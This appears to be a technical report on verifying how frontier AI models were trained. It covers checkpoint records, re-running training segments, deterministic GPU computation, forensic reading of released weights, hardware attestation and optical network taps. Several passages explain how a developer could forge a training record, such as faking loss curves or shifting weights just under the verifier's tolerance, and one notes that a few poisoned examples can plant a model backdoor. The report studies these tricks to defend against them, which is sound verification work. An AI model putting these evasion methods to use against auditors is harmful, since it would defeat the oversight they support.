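How often to save checkpoints depends on who pays for the checking. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, re-running one segment takes 1 per cent of the run's compute, or about 308,000 chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. With ten times as many checkpoints, it takes a tenth of that. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the checkpoints costs about $117,000 a year on the sparser schedule and about $1.2 million on the denser one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a budget of $100 million for a model of this size. On that budget, the denser schedule seems affordable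 for a year or so, but it would be hard to justify paying for it indefinitely.

Their own design stores the weights from every step but keeps only a rolling window of recent ones. With 100 steps in the window, they estimate the cost at under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training. But a verifier would have little time to request a step. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama, so its 30.84 million chip-hours amount to 78 days. If the run took a million steps, each lasted about seven seconds, and a verifier would have to ask to check a step within 11 minutes. A window of one day would need roughly 10,000 TB, and the storage system would also have to write about 120 GB per second continuously. A rolling window suits an automated verifier that sends requests during the run, but an auditor who arrives months later needs ordinary checkpoints.

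The parts of the record that take little storage (settings, seeds, code, hashes and usually the data) are worth keeping for as long as anyone uses the model or a model derived from it. The developer can delete some checkpoints over time, for example by keeping all 1,000 until the first audit is complete and every tenth one after that. The remaining checkpoints will still match their hashes. The developer should always keep the first checkpoint, the last one, and any that was used as the starting point for another model.

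### Tools that exist, and the scale of their tests

A bill of materials lists the components in a product. Software companies already use such lists to track which libraries a program contains, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. But both are only forms to fill in, and Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that neither includes cryptographic verification.

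*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) adds signatures and an independent observer. A user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings to its platform, which trains the model in a sealed container. The platform then hashes the inputs, the software environment and the outputs, and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature, or upload a file to see whether it matches the recorded hash. Producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, which was 3 per cent of the shortest training job (13 seconds) and under 0.2 per cent of the longest (231 seconds).

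These tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, an RTX 3060. The platform handles only classification and regression models in the TensorFlow toolkit, and Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Users can't run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. This restriction would prevent frontier developers from using the platform, since they write their own training software. The bill of materials describes the job's inputs and outputs, but re-running a segment requires the checkpoints in between.

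Model signing is far more mature but covers less. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format and size. It hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Sigstore, one of the signing services it supports, also records each signature in a public append-only log. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the format.

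Companies use this tool on finished models, but a developer could also run it on each checkpoint. Most of the added work is hashing. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, an 810 GB checkpoint takes 13.5 minutes on one core and 13 seconds on 64. The servers in a cluster can each hash their own part while training continues.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system developed at Intel Labs that follows a model from data preparation to deployment. At each stage the system runs the work in a protected area of the processor, hashes everything that goes in or comes out, and signs a statement containing the hashes. Each statement also contains the hashes of the statements about its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through the models it was derived from. Training overhead stayed below 8 per cent in preliminary tests of fine-tuning BERT (a small language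 model from 2018) and adapting a model that ranks search results. The protection applied to the main processor, but most training takes place on GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues list attesting them as a remaining difficulty. EQTY Lab sells a comparable product, and *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) gives the vendor's own figure for its overhead, 10 per cent on a medical imaging model.

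Liu and Sharma's system comes closest to recording a large language model's whole training run. Hashing full copies of the weights after every update would be slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. Altering only a few weights changes the sketch, so a forger who wants to keep it intact has to alter many, which re-runs of randomly chosen updates are more likely to expose. A verifier can also check whether a particular text was in the training data. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use, including re-runs of 1 per cent of the updates.

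That model is still 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and 19 per cent more time would be a large overhead for a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing intermediate results on the GPUs would add only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent at Llama's scale, but nobody has built their system yet.

### What a signed record does not prove

A signature shows that a record has not changed since it was signed, but not that the record was true. If a developer removes forbidden files from its data list and then signs the list, every later check of the signature will succeed. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance on signing (2026) makes this limit explicit by ending each claim with "as attested by identity A", whether the claim is that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process or achieved a certain test score. A verifier who has no reason to trust A learns only who is responsible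 for the claim.

Committing early and often makes lying harder but not impossible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that if no independent witness watches the cluster, a developer could commit, on schedule, to consistent records of computations that never took place. Such records might also look normal. Nguyen and colleagues faked the last part of some runs by repeating genuine training statistics with a little noise added, then tested three anomaly detectors on them. Given one fake and one honest run, the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A verifier should therefore give little weight to smooth loss curves and plausible gradient statistics. Re-running parts of the recorded training gives much stronger evidence.

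A record's trustworthiness also depends on who makes it. AIBoMGen's signature is more trustworthy than a developer's own because the platform runs and monitors the training itself, but an attacker who stole its private key could forge any record, and poisoned data in a valid format would pass unnoticed. Liu and Sharma's system runs on the developer's own machines. In the practical version, its security depends on a deliberately obscured program that they assume the developer can't copy or modify. That assumption may hold for academic leaderboards, for which they built the system, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a government.

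### Reinforcement learning

*OVIG*'s method of fixing the batches beforehand doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem for later, even though they think frontier capabilities increasingly depend on this kind of training. The developer can still commit in advance to the starting weights, the set of tasks, the program that scores the answers, the random seeds, and the rule for discarding attempts, but it has to commit to the rest in stages as the run produces it.

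1. The developer hashes the current weights.
2. The model attempts a batch of tasks and the scoring program grades the attempts.
3. The developer builds a Merkle tree over all the attempts and scores, including those it will discard, and lodges the root.
4. Only then does it update the weights, and the next round begins.

An outside party holds each root before the update, so the developer can't invent attempts later to explain weights it already has. Liu and Sharma's software commits to each batch as it is used and could probably work for the third step, but they tested it only on ordinary pre-training.

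The developer could still include text written by a person or another company's model and label it as the model's own attempt. To catch this, a verifier can load the weights from that round and calculate how likely they were to produce the text. Reinforcement learning systems often let generation run a few updates behind training, so each attempt needs a label with the hash of the weights that produced it.

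The developer should save in full any training data that come from outside and cannot be regenerated, such as search results, output from live software, ratings by human workers, and scores from a model run by another company. Suppliers of ratings or scores could sign each batch before handing it over, so that the verifier does not have to rely on the developer's account of what the supplier sent.

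Text takes up little space. A trillion generated tokens need 4 TB, or 8 TB if the developer also stores the probability the model gave to each. Weights again take up more. Keeping a snapshot of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 5,000 updates would take about 4,000 TB. Saving a full checkpoint every 50 updates instead would take 486 TB in total, and the verifier could recreate the versions in between from the saved attempts.

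## Checking a record by re-running parts of it

Hashes can't show that training on the recorded data would have turned one checkpoint into the next. The most direct check is to repeat that piece of training and compare the weights.

### Proof-of-Learning and a stricter version

Jia and colleagues described the basic procedure in 2021 and called it Proof-of-Learning. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, together with the settings and the batches used in between. The verifier loads the checkpoint W(t), repeats the next k steps on the recorded batches, and obtains its own weights W′(t+k). It accepts the segment if

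d( W′(t+k), W(t+k) ) ≤ δ

where W(t+k) is the next checkpoint in the record, d is a measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than the differences between honest repeats, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained from different random seeds.

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the weights has no training record. If forging one costs at least as much as training the model, the thief saves nothing by stealing it, so for this purpose the scheme only has to make forgery expensive. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay for both the run and the forgery. Shavit's stricter version, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, has to withstand such a developer. Researchers have since forged records that passed early versions of Proof-of-Learning.

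### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a share f of the segments is false and the verifier picks n of them at random. The chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)^n. With 1 per cent of segments false and 300 samples, that is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The length of the run hardly matters, provided it has many more segments than the verifier samples.

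The amount of computation to repeat, however, depends heavily on how long each segment is. For a run of one million steps, a verifier who wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a forgery must repeat the following amounts.

| False share of the record | If segments are 1,000 steps long | If segments are single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 segments (2.9% of the run) | 29 steps (0.003%) |
| 1% | 258 segments (26%) | about 300 steps (0.03%) |
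| 0.1% | 950 segments (95%) | about 3,000 steps (0.3%) |

If training Llama 3.1 405B took a million steps, repeating 258 long segments would use about 8 million chip-hours, while repeating 300 single steps would use about 9,000.

To check a single step, the verifier needs the weights and optimiser state from immediately before it. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have to repeat about 500 steps on average to recreate them. For 300 requests, that comes to 15 per cent of the run. A rolling window avoids this repetition for requests made during training, if it holds the optimiser state as well as the weights. Otherwise the developer has to save checkpoints more often or accept a weaker check.

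The right number of samples also depends on the claim. If the claim concerns total compute, a few false steps make little difference, and a verifier could reasonably look only for forgeries covering 10 per cent of the record. A claim about training data is much harder to check this way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a few training examples are enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Those examples might all be in one step out of a million, and 300 samples would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. For their own model, Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers so that every step is checked. This is possible because they published all the data and checkpoints, which a commercial developer would rarely do.

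### Testing the data without retraining

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of their tests relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts text it has just seen in training better than comparable new text. This advantage fades as training continues.

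The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts the batches that the developer claims to have used just before saving it. If the checkpoint predicts those batches no better than other data, the developer probably did not train on them at that point. The test runs the model without training it, so it takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text. It needs no optimiser state, and small rounding errors hardly affect it.

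The developer also commits to its random seed. In experiments on small language models, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known at the time from Proof-of-Learning research. But the evidence is statistical, and Donaghy and colleagues object that such tests could miss the few examples needed for a backdoor. The tests seem most useful as a first check of the whole record, since they take little compute and help a verifier decide which parts to re-run exactly.

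### Why two honest runs differ

Because computers round after each operation, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on how the software splits up the work. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why the order varies. Using four GPUs instead of two changes where the software divides a sum. Some kernels, the small programs that perform single operations on a GPU, add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the order may differ between runs even on the same machine. Other software times several kernels at the start and picks the fastest, which may change from run to run.

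Results also vary between different chips. One chip may round once after a multiplication and an addition, while another rounds after each operation. Some treat very small numbers as zero. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips. Ordinary data-loading software may also deliver the batches in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

When a finished model generates text, the type of chip can affect the result. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifiable inference, two separate machines with H100s always produced identical results, but an A100 and an H100 never did. The differences are larger in training, because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes attempts to repeat the training of Pythia, a language model with public data, code and checkpoints. Every attempt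 deviated somewhat from the original run. Some of the published checkpoint files were also corrupt, so a verifier could easily have started from the wrong weights.

The problem is worse with the 4-bit number formats that developers increasingly use to save memory and time. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with a 4-bit format as with a 16-bit one. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and Nvidia chips with ordinary 4-bit software, using the same starting weights and batches. Over 200 steps, the two runs' losses (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) differed by a median of 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on source code. The largest differences were 13 and 20 per cent.

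### What a tolerance lets through

If the verifier accepts differences as large as these, a dishonest developer can shift the weights by slightly less than δ in each segment, in whatever direction it chooses, and record the result as the next checkpoint. The verifier starts every re-run from the recorded checkpoint, so it checks each shift separately and does not detect their sum. Over 1,000 segments, the developer could in principle move the weights by almost 1,000δ. Honest errors add up to less because they point in different directions and partly cancel out.

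Shorter segments give honest runs less time to drift apart, so the verifier can set a lower tolerance. Using the same chips and software as the developer helps more. Only a tolerance of zero leaves no room for a false result to pass, and that requires honest runs to produce exactly the same result every time. The verifier can then compare two hashes instead of terabytes of weights.

### Making runs agree exactly

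Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got different types of GPU to produce the same results by logging rounding decisions. The developer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the intermediate results, which usually removes the small differences between their chips. This fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. If both round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on the developer's chip becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's becomes 3. The developer records in the log that this value was rounded down, and the auditor rounds it down too.

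An auditor should follow the log only for values very close to a halfway point. Otherwise, the developer could use the log to steer the calculation. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and a small image model to exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. A frontier run performs far more operations, so its log would probably become unwieldy.

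Re-running the training is cheaper on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same division of work, because the developer then only has to choose kernels that always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. On a $100 million run, that would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models.

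In the test on eight H100s, each GPU stored a slice of the model and fetched the other slices when it needed them. Many large runs also use tensor parallelism, which divides single matrix multiplications among several GPUs and constantly adds up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way of adding these results is not deterministic for messages above 128 MB, and that the deterministic settings lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth. If this communication normally takes up a tenth of each training step, the step would take 18 to 81 per cent longer with those settings. They propose writing special software for this addition. Meta used tensor parallelism for Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers' estimate of 2 to 10 per cent total overhead at that scale will hold for a run like Meta's only if the software works.

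An auditor might not have the developer's type of chip, or might have far fewer of them. Rhyner and colleagues found a way around this for a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Its numbers can take only a few values, so every product is a whole multiple of some small unit. The chip adds the products in a register that can hold whole numbers up to 2^24 exactly. If the products' absolute values add up to less than that, the chip doesn't round and the order of addition doesn't matter. On web text, this was true of 99.2 per cent of the matrix results they examined. Their software, CertiSum, uses quick upper bounds to confirm that the chip's result is exact, and uses slower methods to recalculate the results it can't confirm this way. For some operations it uses the slower methods from the start.

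With CertiSum, the AMD and Nvidia runs had identical losses at all 200 steps and identical final weights and optimiser states. The results also stayed the same when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run. Each training step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than with comparable inexact software on larger inputs, and up to 77.3 per cent longer on smaller ones. But on the larger inputs, CertiSum was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. A developer that now trains in 16-bit could therefore switch without losing speed, though it would give up the speed it could have gained from 4-bit training. The tests used at most four GPUs, so they don't show how well the method works on thousands.

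OPEN-1B is the largest finished example. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step exactly on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Their software always adds numbers in the same order, and it calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position. It also uses the same sequence of training text, whatever the size of the cluster. To replay a step, a single machine does each GPU's share in turn and combines the results in the order the cluster used. At the speeds they report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step that took the cluster less than half a minute.

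This makes training far slower. On 48 H100s, the software processed 217,500 tokens per second without hashing, compared with 1.14 million for standard PyTorch. When it also hashed the model's complete state after every step, as it did in the real run, it processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Most of the hashing time is spent copying data out of the GPU, and Gensyn hopes to avoid this copying by hashing on the GPU.

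| Test | What can change without affecting the result | Largest test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Nothing | 7 billion parameters, 8 GPUs | 1.6–8.2% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Number of GPUs, division of work, AMD or Nvidia | 14 billion parameters for speed; 8 billion, on up to 4 GPUs, for exactness | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Almost any hardware | 1.6 billion parameters, 48 GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times slower, without hashing |

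Only the overhead in the first row seems acceptable to a frontier developer today. With that option, the auditor needs the same type of chip as the developer. It may need fewer of them if it replays each GPU's share of the work in turn, as Gensyn does, but it would still need enough machines to hold the model. Nobody has shown this combination at frontier scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) offers some evidence that the developer's part is feasible, since it describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end.

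### Finding the first step in dispute

When two parties disagree about the result of a training run, a referee can settle the dispute by repeating a single step. Suppose a trainer and an auditor each run the same million steps, keep a hash of the weights after every step, and end with different models. The referee asks both for their hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, and if not, they diverged at that step or earlier. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so after 20 comparisons the referee knows the first step on which they disagree. The referee then repeats that step from the last weights both sides agreed on to see whose result is correct.

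Srivastava and colleagues use such a search with hashes arranged in a Merkle tree. Verde, a system that Gensyn researchers published in 2025, then searches the disputed step for a single operation, which even a referee with little computing power can repeat. Both methods need determinism, because otherwise two honest parties would already disagree at the first step. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Verde also assumes all chips round the same way, which is not true of low-precision formats.

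For a frontier model, this method looks impractical as the main check because somebody would have to pay for a second complete run, but it is very useful after a sampled re-run fails. If a 1,000-step segment doesn't match, ten questions are enough to find the first bad step, and the two sides can then examine that step together instead of the whole segment. This only works if the developer has already submitted a hash for every step.

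### Whether determinism would drive work elsewhere

Some engineers object that exact repetition is too demanding because the training framework, the maths libraries, the network software, every custom kernel and the data pipeline must all be deterministic. Chip makers keep much of this code closed. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but it raises an error if an operation has no deterministic version, and its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. An update could break determinism without anyone noticing. Deterministic execution would also slow honest and dishonest work equally, so developers would have a reason to move both to machines that nobody monitors.

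Inference, at least, appears to be normally deterministic under fixed conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes repeated runs that matched exactly when the chip model, software, number format and division of work were fixed. The exceptions came from particular kernels, and the same model gave identical results with a different kernel.

Training is harder to repeat exactly, but developers have their own reasons to want to do so. An engineer who can repeat a failed step exactly can tell a software bug from random variation. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's attempts and another calculates how to update the weights. If rounding makes the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same token, the model is in effect learning from attempts by a slightly different model. Developers already accept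 considerable slowdowns to prevent this. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that making the output of text generation independent of batch size added 10 to 33 per cent to its running time, and making it independent of the number of GPUs added another 5 to 30 per cent.

A verifier only needs the software to stay the same within a segment, so the developer can install updates at checkpoints and record each change. A rule could also require determinism only for runs above a compute threshold, exempting small experiments and customer traffic. If determinism added 2 to 8 per cent overhead, few developers would find it worth hiding a large cluster to avoid it, but at 60 per cent some might. The objection therefore remains strong for runs that depend on tensor parallelism, at least until someone writes the missing software.

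False alarms are a harder problem, which determinism does not fully solve. A verifier can't tell from a failed re-run alone whether the cause was fraud, a faulty chip or its own mistake. If hardware faults spoil 1 per cent of honest segments, a verifier that samples 300 segments will find at least one mismatch in 95 per cent of its audits, even when nobody has cheated. It might then get used to dismissing mismatches and miss real cheating. Before the first real audit, both sides should measure how often honest segments fail. They should also agree that a mismatch will lead first to another re-run on different machines, then to a search for the first bad step, and only then to an accusation.

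### Checkpoint forensics

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, re-ran the very beginning of several training runs without help from the developers. He used the published weights of open models to infer which type of GPU had produced their starting values, a method he called checkpoint forensics. He published the study on 12 November 2026 on the website of his research group, Unemployment Labs.

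It relies on the quirk of random-number generation that Gensyn had to remove from its software. PyTorch splits the work of generating a model's random starting weights among many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a small example. With 48 threads, one thread's random numbers fill positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers fill positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore reveals the number of processing units, which is 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation and 148 or 152 for its newer Blackwell chips.

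Training overwrites most of a model's starting weights, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced the surviving weights, then tested the best candidates on weights he had left out of the search. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China without a licence.

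DePue also repeated the initialisation on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the result was reversed. Both models used the same seed, and changing it by one eliminated the matches. He then applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, it gave the right answer for all of them.

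The result is strong evidence about initialisation but weaker evidence about the training that followed, because a developer could create the starting weights on one machine and train on others. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the study claims only to support "without proving" the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. The study does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules, and a Chinese company may have rented them abroad. DePue estimated how many GPUs some of the runs needed, but those figures depend on assumptions about training time and efficiency that can't be confirmed from the weights.

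The method also does not identify an exact chip, because all Hopper models leave the same pattern as one another, and so do the B200 and B300. An AMD MI300X with about half of its processing units switched off can also imitate Blackwell's layout. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining the numbers themselves, and considers it very unlikely for the other five. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the code is public, but that the published files cover only five sets of weights and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

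The technique could also help a verifier check whether a model was built from a parent model. DePue found that most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has the Hopper pattern while a small part matches Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added new weights to an older model. This would contradict a training record showing that the whole model was trained from scratch on Blackwell. But now that developers know about this evidence, they can easily avoid leaving it by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or with a generator like Gensyn's, which gives the same numbers on every chip.

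## Evidence from chips, servers and network cables

A successful re-run supports the developer's training record, but it doesn't show which chips did the original work, when they did it, or what the developer's other chips were doing at the time. To find that out, the verifier needs an independent device that records some aspect of the computation as it happens, in a form the developer can't change afterwards. The device could be part of the AI chip, a card in the server or a box on the network cable. Developers can use some of these already, but others would take most of a decade to become common.

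### Attestation on current chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, giving every GPU a unique identity. When the GPU starts, it runs a check called secure boot to verify that Nvidia signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The keys and the circuits that run this check are called the chip's root of trust because every later check relies on them.

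The GPU can then prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. A typical attestation goes like this.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU collects the hashes of its firmware and security settings, which it recorded while starting up.
3. It signs these hashes together with the random number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia.
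5. The verifier compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference list for approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a reply recorded when the GPU was still running unmodified firmware. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service for customers who don't want to do the checking themselves.

A valid reply proves that a particular, genuine GPU was running approved firmware at about that moment. The reply would be the same whether the GPU was training a declared model, training a secret one or doing nothing, so it proves nothing about the training job. Attestation is probably most useful for now in the compute log. If every GPU attests at the start of each job, the serial numbers in the log belong to real chips, and a developer can't invent extra ones to account for missing chip-hours.

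Confidential computing extends attestation to the software that uses the chip. The server's main processor runs the job in a sealed virtual machine, encrypts the machine's memory so that even the server's owner can't read it, and hashes the software it started with. If the program inside also hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces, the verifier receives a signed statement that program A read dataset B on GPU C and produced weights D. This is close to what a verifier wants, but someone still has to inspect program A's code, because a dishonest program could hash one dataset and train on another.

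Scale is another difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated the point in April 2026 but relied on the 2025 report, so the claim may be out of date. A developer should test the feature on a cluster of realistic size before promising evidence from it.

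The paper also notes that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an older technology for isolating programs on ordinary processors. An owner with physical access to the hardware can defeat all of these protections, so they are much more convincing when the developer rents its chips from a company with no interest in helping it cheat.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records

NVIDIA (2026) made a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence generally available in May. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and views them on a dashboard. The readings include each GPU's utilisation, power draw, temperature, memory bandwidth and hardware errors, the condition of the links between chips, and the driver and firmware versions. These cover much of the hardware data that a compute log needs.

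The service checks identity using the attestation process described above. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on the newer two. On an H100, a Hopper chip, it would therefore provide an inventory without this cryptographic check.

Nvidia developed a method to estimate a GPU's location from how long messages take to travel between it and Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network equipment adds delays, so the real distance is usually much shorter. The owner can delay a reply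 to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer, unless the secret key has left the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

With readings from several servers, a verifier could probably distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring buildings. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations during audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

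Fleet Intelligence has obvious gaps as evidence about training. It doesn't record a job's data, code or purpose. The GPU signs its identity and firmware, but the utilisation and power readings pass through the owner's operating system. An owner could presumably run an altered copy of the agent that reports lower figures, unless something also attests to the agent. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia now requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs are only about 0.5 per cent of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

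### Open roots of trust

A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust Nvidia, which issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the list of approved versions. An American customer may accept this, but the Chinese government probably would not, since Nvidia could sign firmware that produces false reports if the US government ordered it to.

One response is to publish the design of the root of trust. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, is an open design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block that manufacturers can build into their own processors. Both check firmware at start-up, protect keys and support attestation. Because the designs are public, anyone can look for mistakes or hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of these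 designs into the security processor they want to add to future AI chips.

A public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes this objection in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a weakness in a chip by changing only the impurities that factories add to silicon. Because the circuits and layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would struggle to find the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control have also tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

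Manufacturers should still publish their designs, because accidental flaws and crude backdoors are more common than altered impurities. But if the developer and the verifier are rival governments, Cankaya's argument seems right, and they need a method that doesn't depend on a shared chip.

### Network taps

Cankaya's 2026 working draft describes a system in which each side trusts only its own electronics. The owner can add it to existing data centres, and it could in principle use only parts already on the market.

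Large clusters communicate through glass fibres. An optical splitter copies this traffic by joining the cores of two fibres so that part of the light goes each way. The splitter has no electronics, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The financial industry already copies network traffic similarly. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp exchange traffic, and European financial rules require such timestamped evidence for audits.

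In Cankaya's system, the verifier's tap receives the copied traffic and hashes it in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The tap's circuits perform one fixed task, so nobody can reprogram it, and it doesn't interpret what the packets contain. Only the hashes leave the building. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that explains what each range of hashes represents, such as a file download or a reply to a customer.

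Any developer would worry about a rival's device that receives all its traffic, so a second splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends out. The developer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. To remove any such information, the developer's equipment converts the signal into electricity and back into light before the signal leaves the building. The verifier's tap gets a copy of the converted signal to check that the developer hasn't changed any hashes.

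Months later, the verifier can choose some of these hashes at random and demand the traffic behind them. The developer feeds that traffic into a sealed set of computers in its own data centre, whose only outside connections are the monitored links. The set includes at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the files, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the computation and tests whether it complied with the rules. The verdict is released only if all the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns little more than that the hashes it asked about passed.

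The GPUs that repeat the computation don't need to be trustworthy. A very simple trusted device sends them the inputs but not the result the developer claimed, so even a GPU with a hidden backdoor can't copy that result and has to do the computation.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. When a repeated computation gives a different result or the clusters disagree, the cause could be a fault, and the two sides have to investigate. The verifier's machine could also cause disagreements deliberately to leak secrets, since each blocked verdict can reveal one bit. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on how many such failures to accept before treating them as suspicious.

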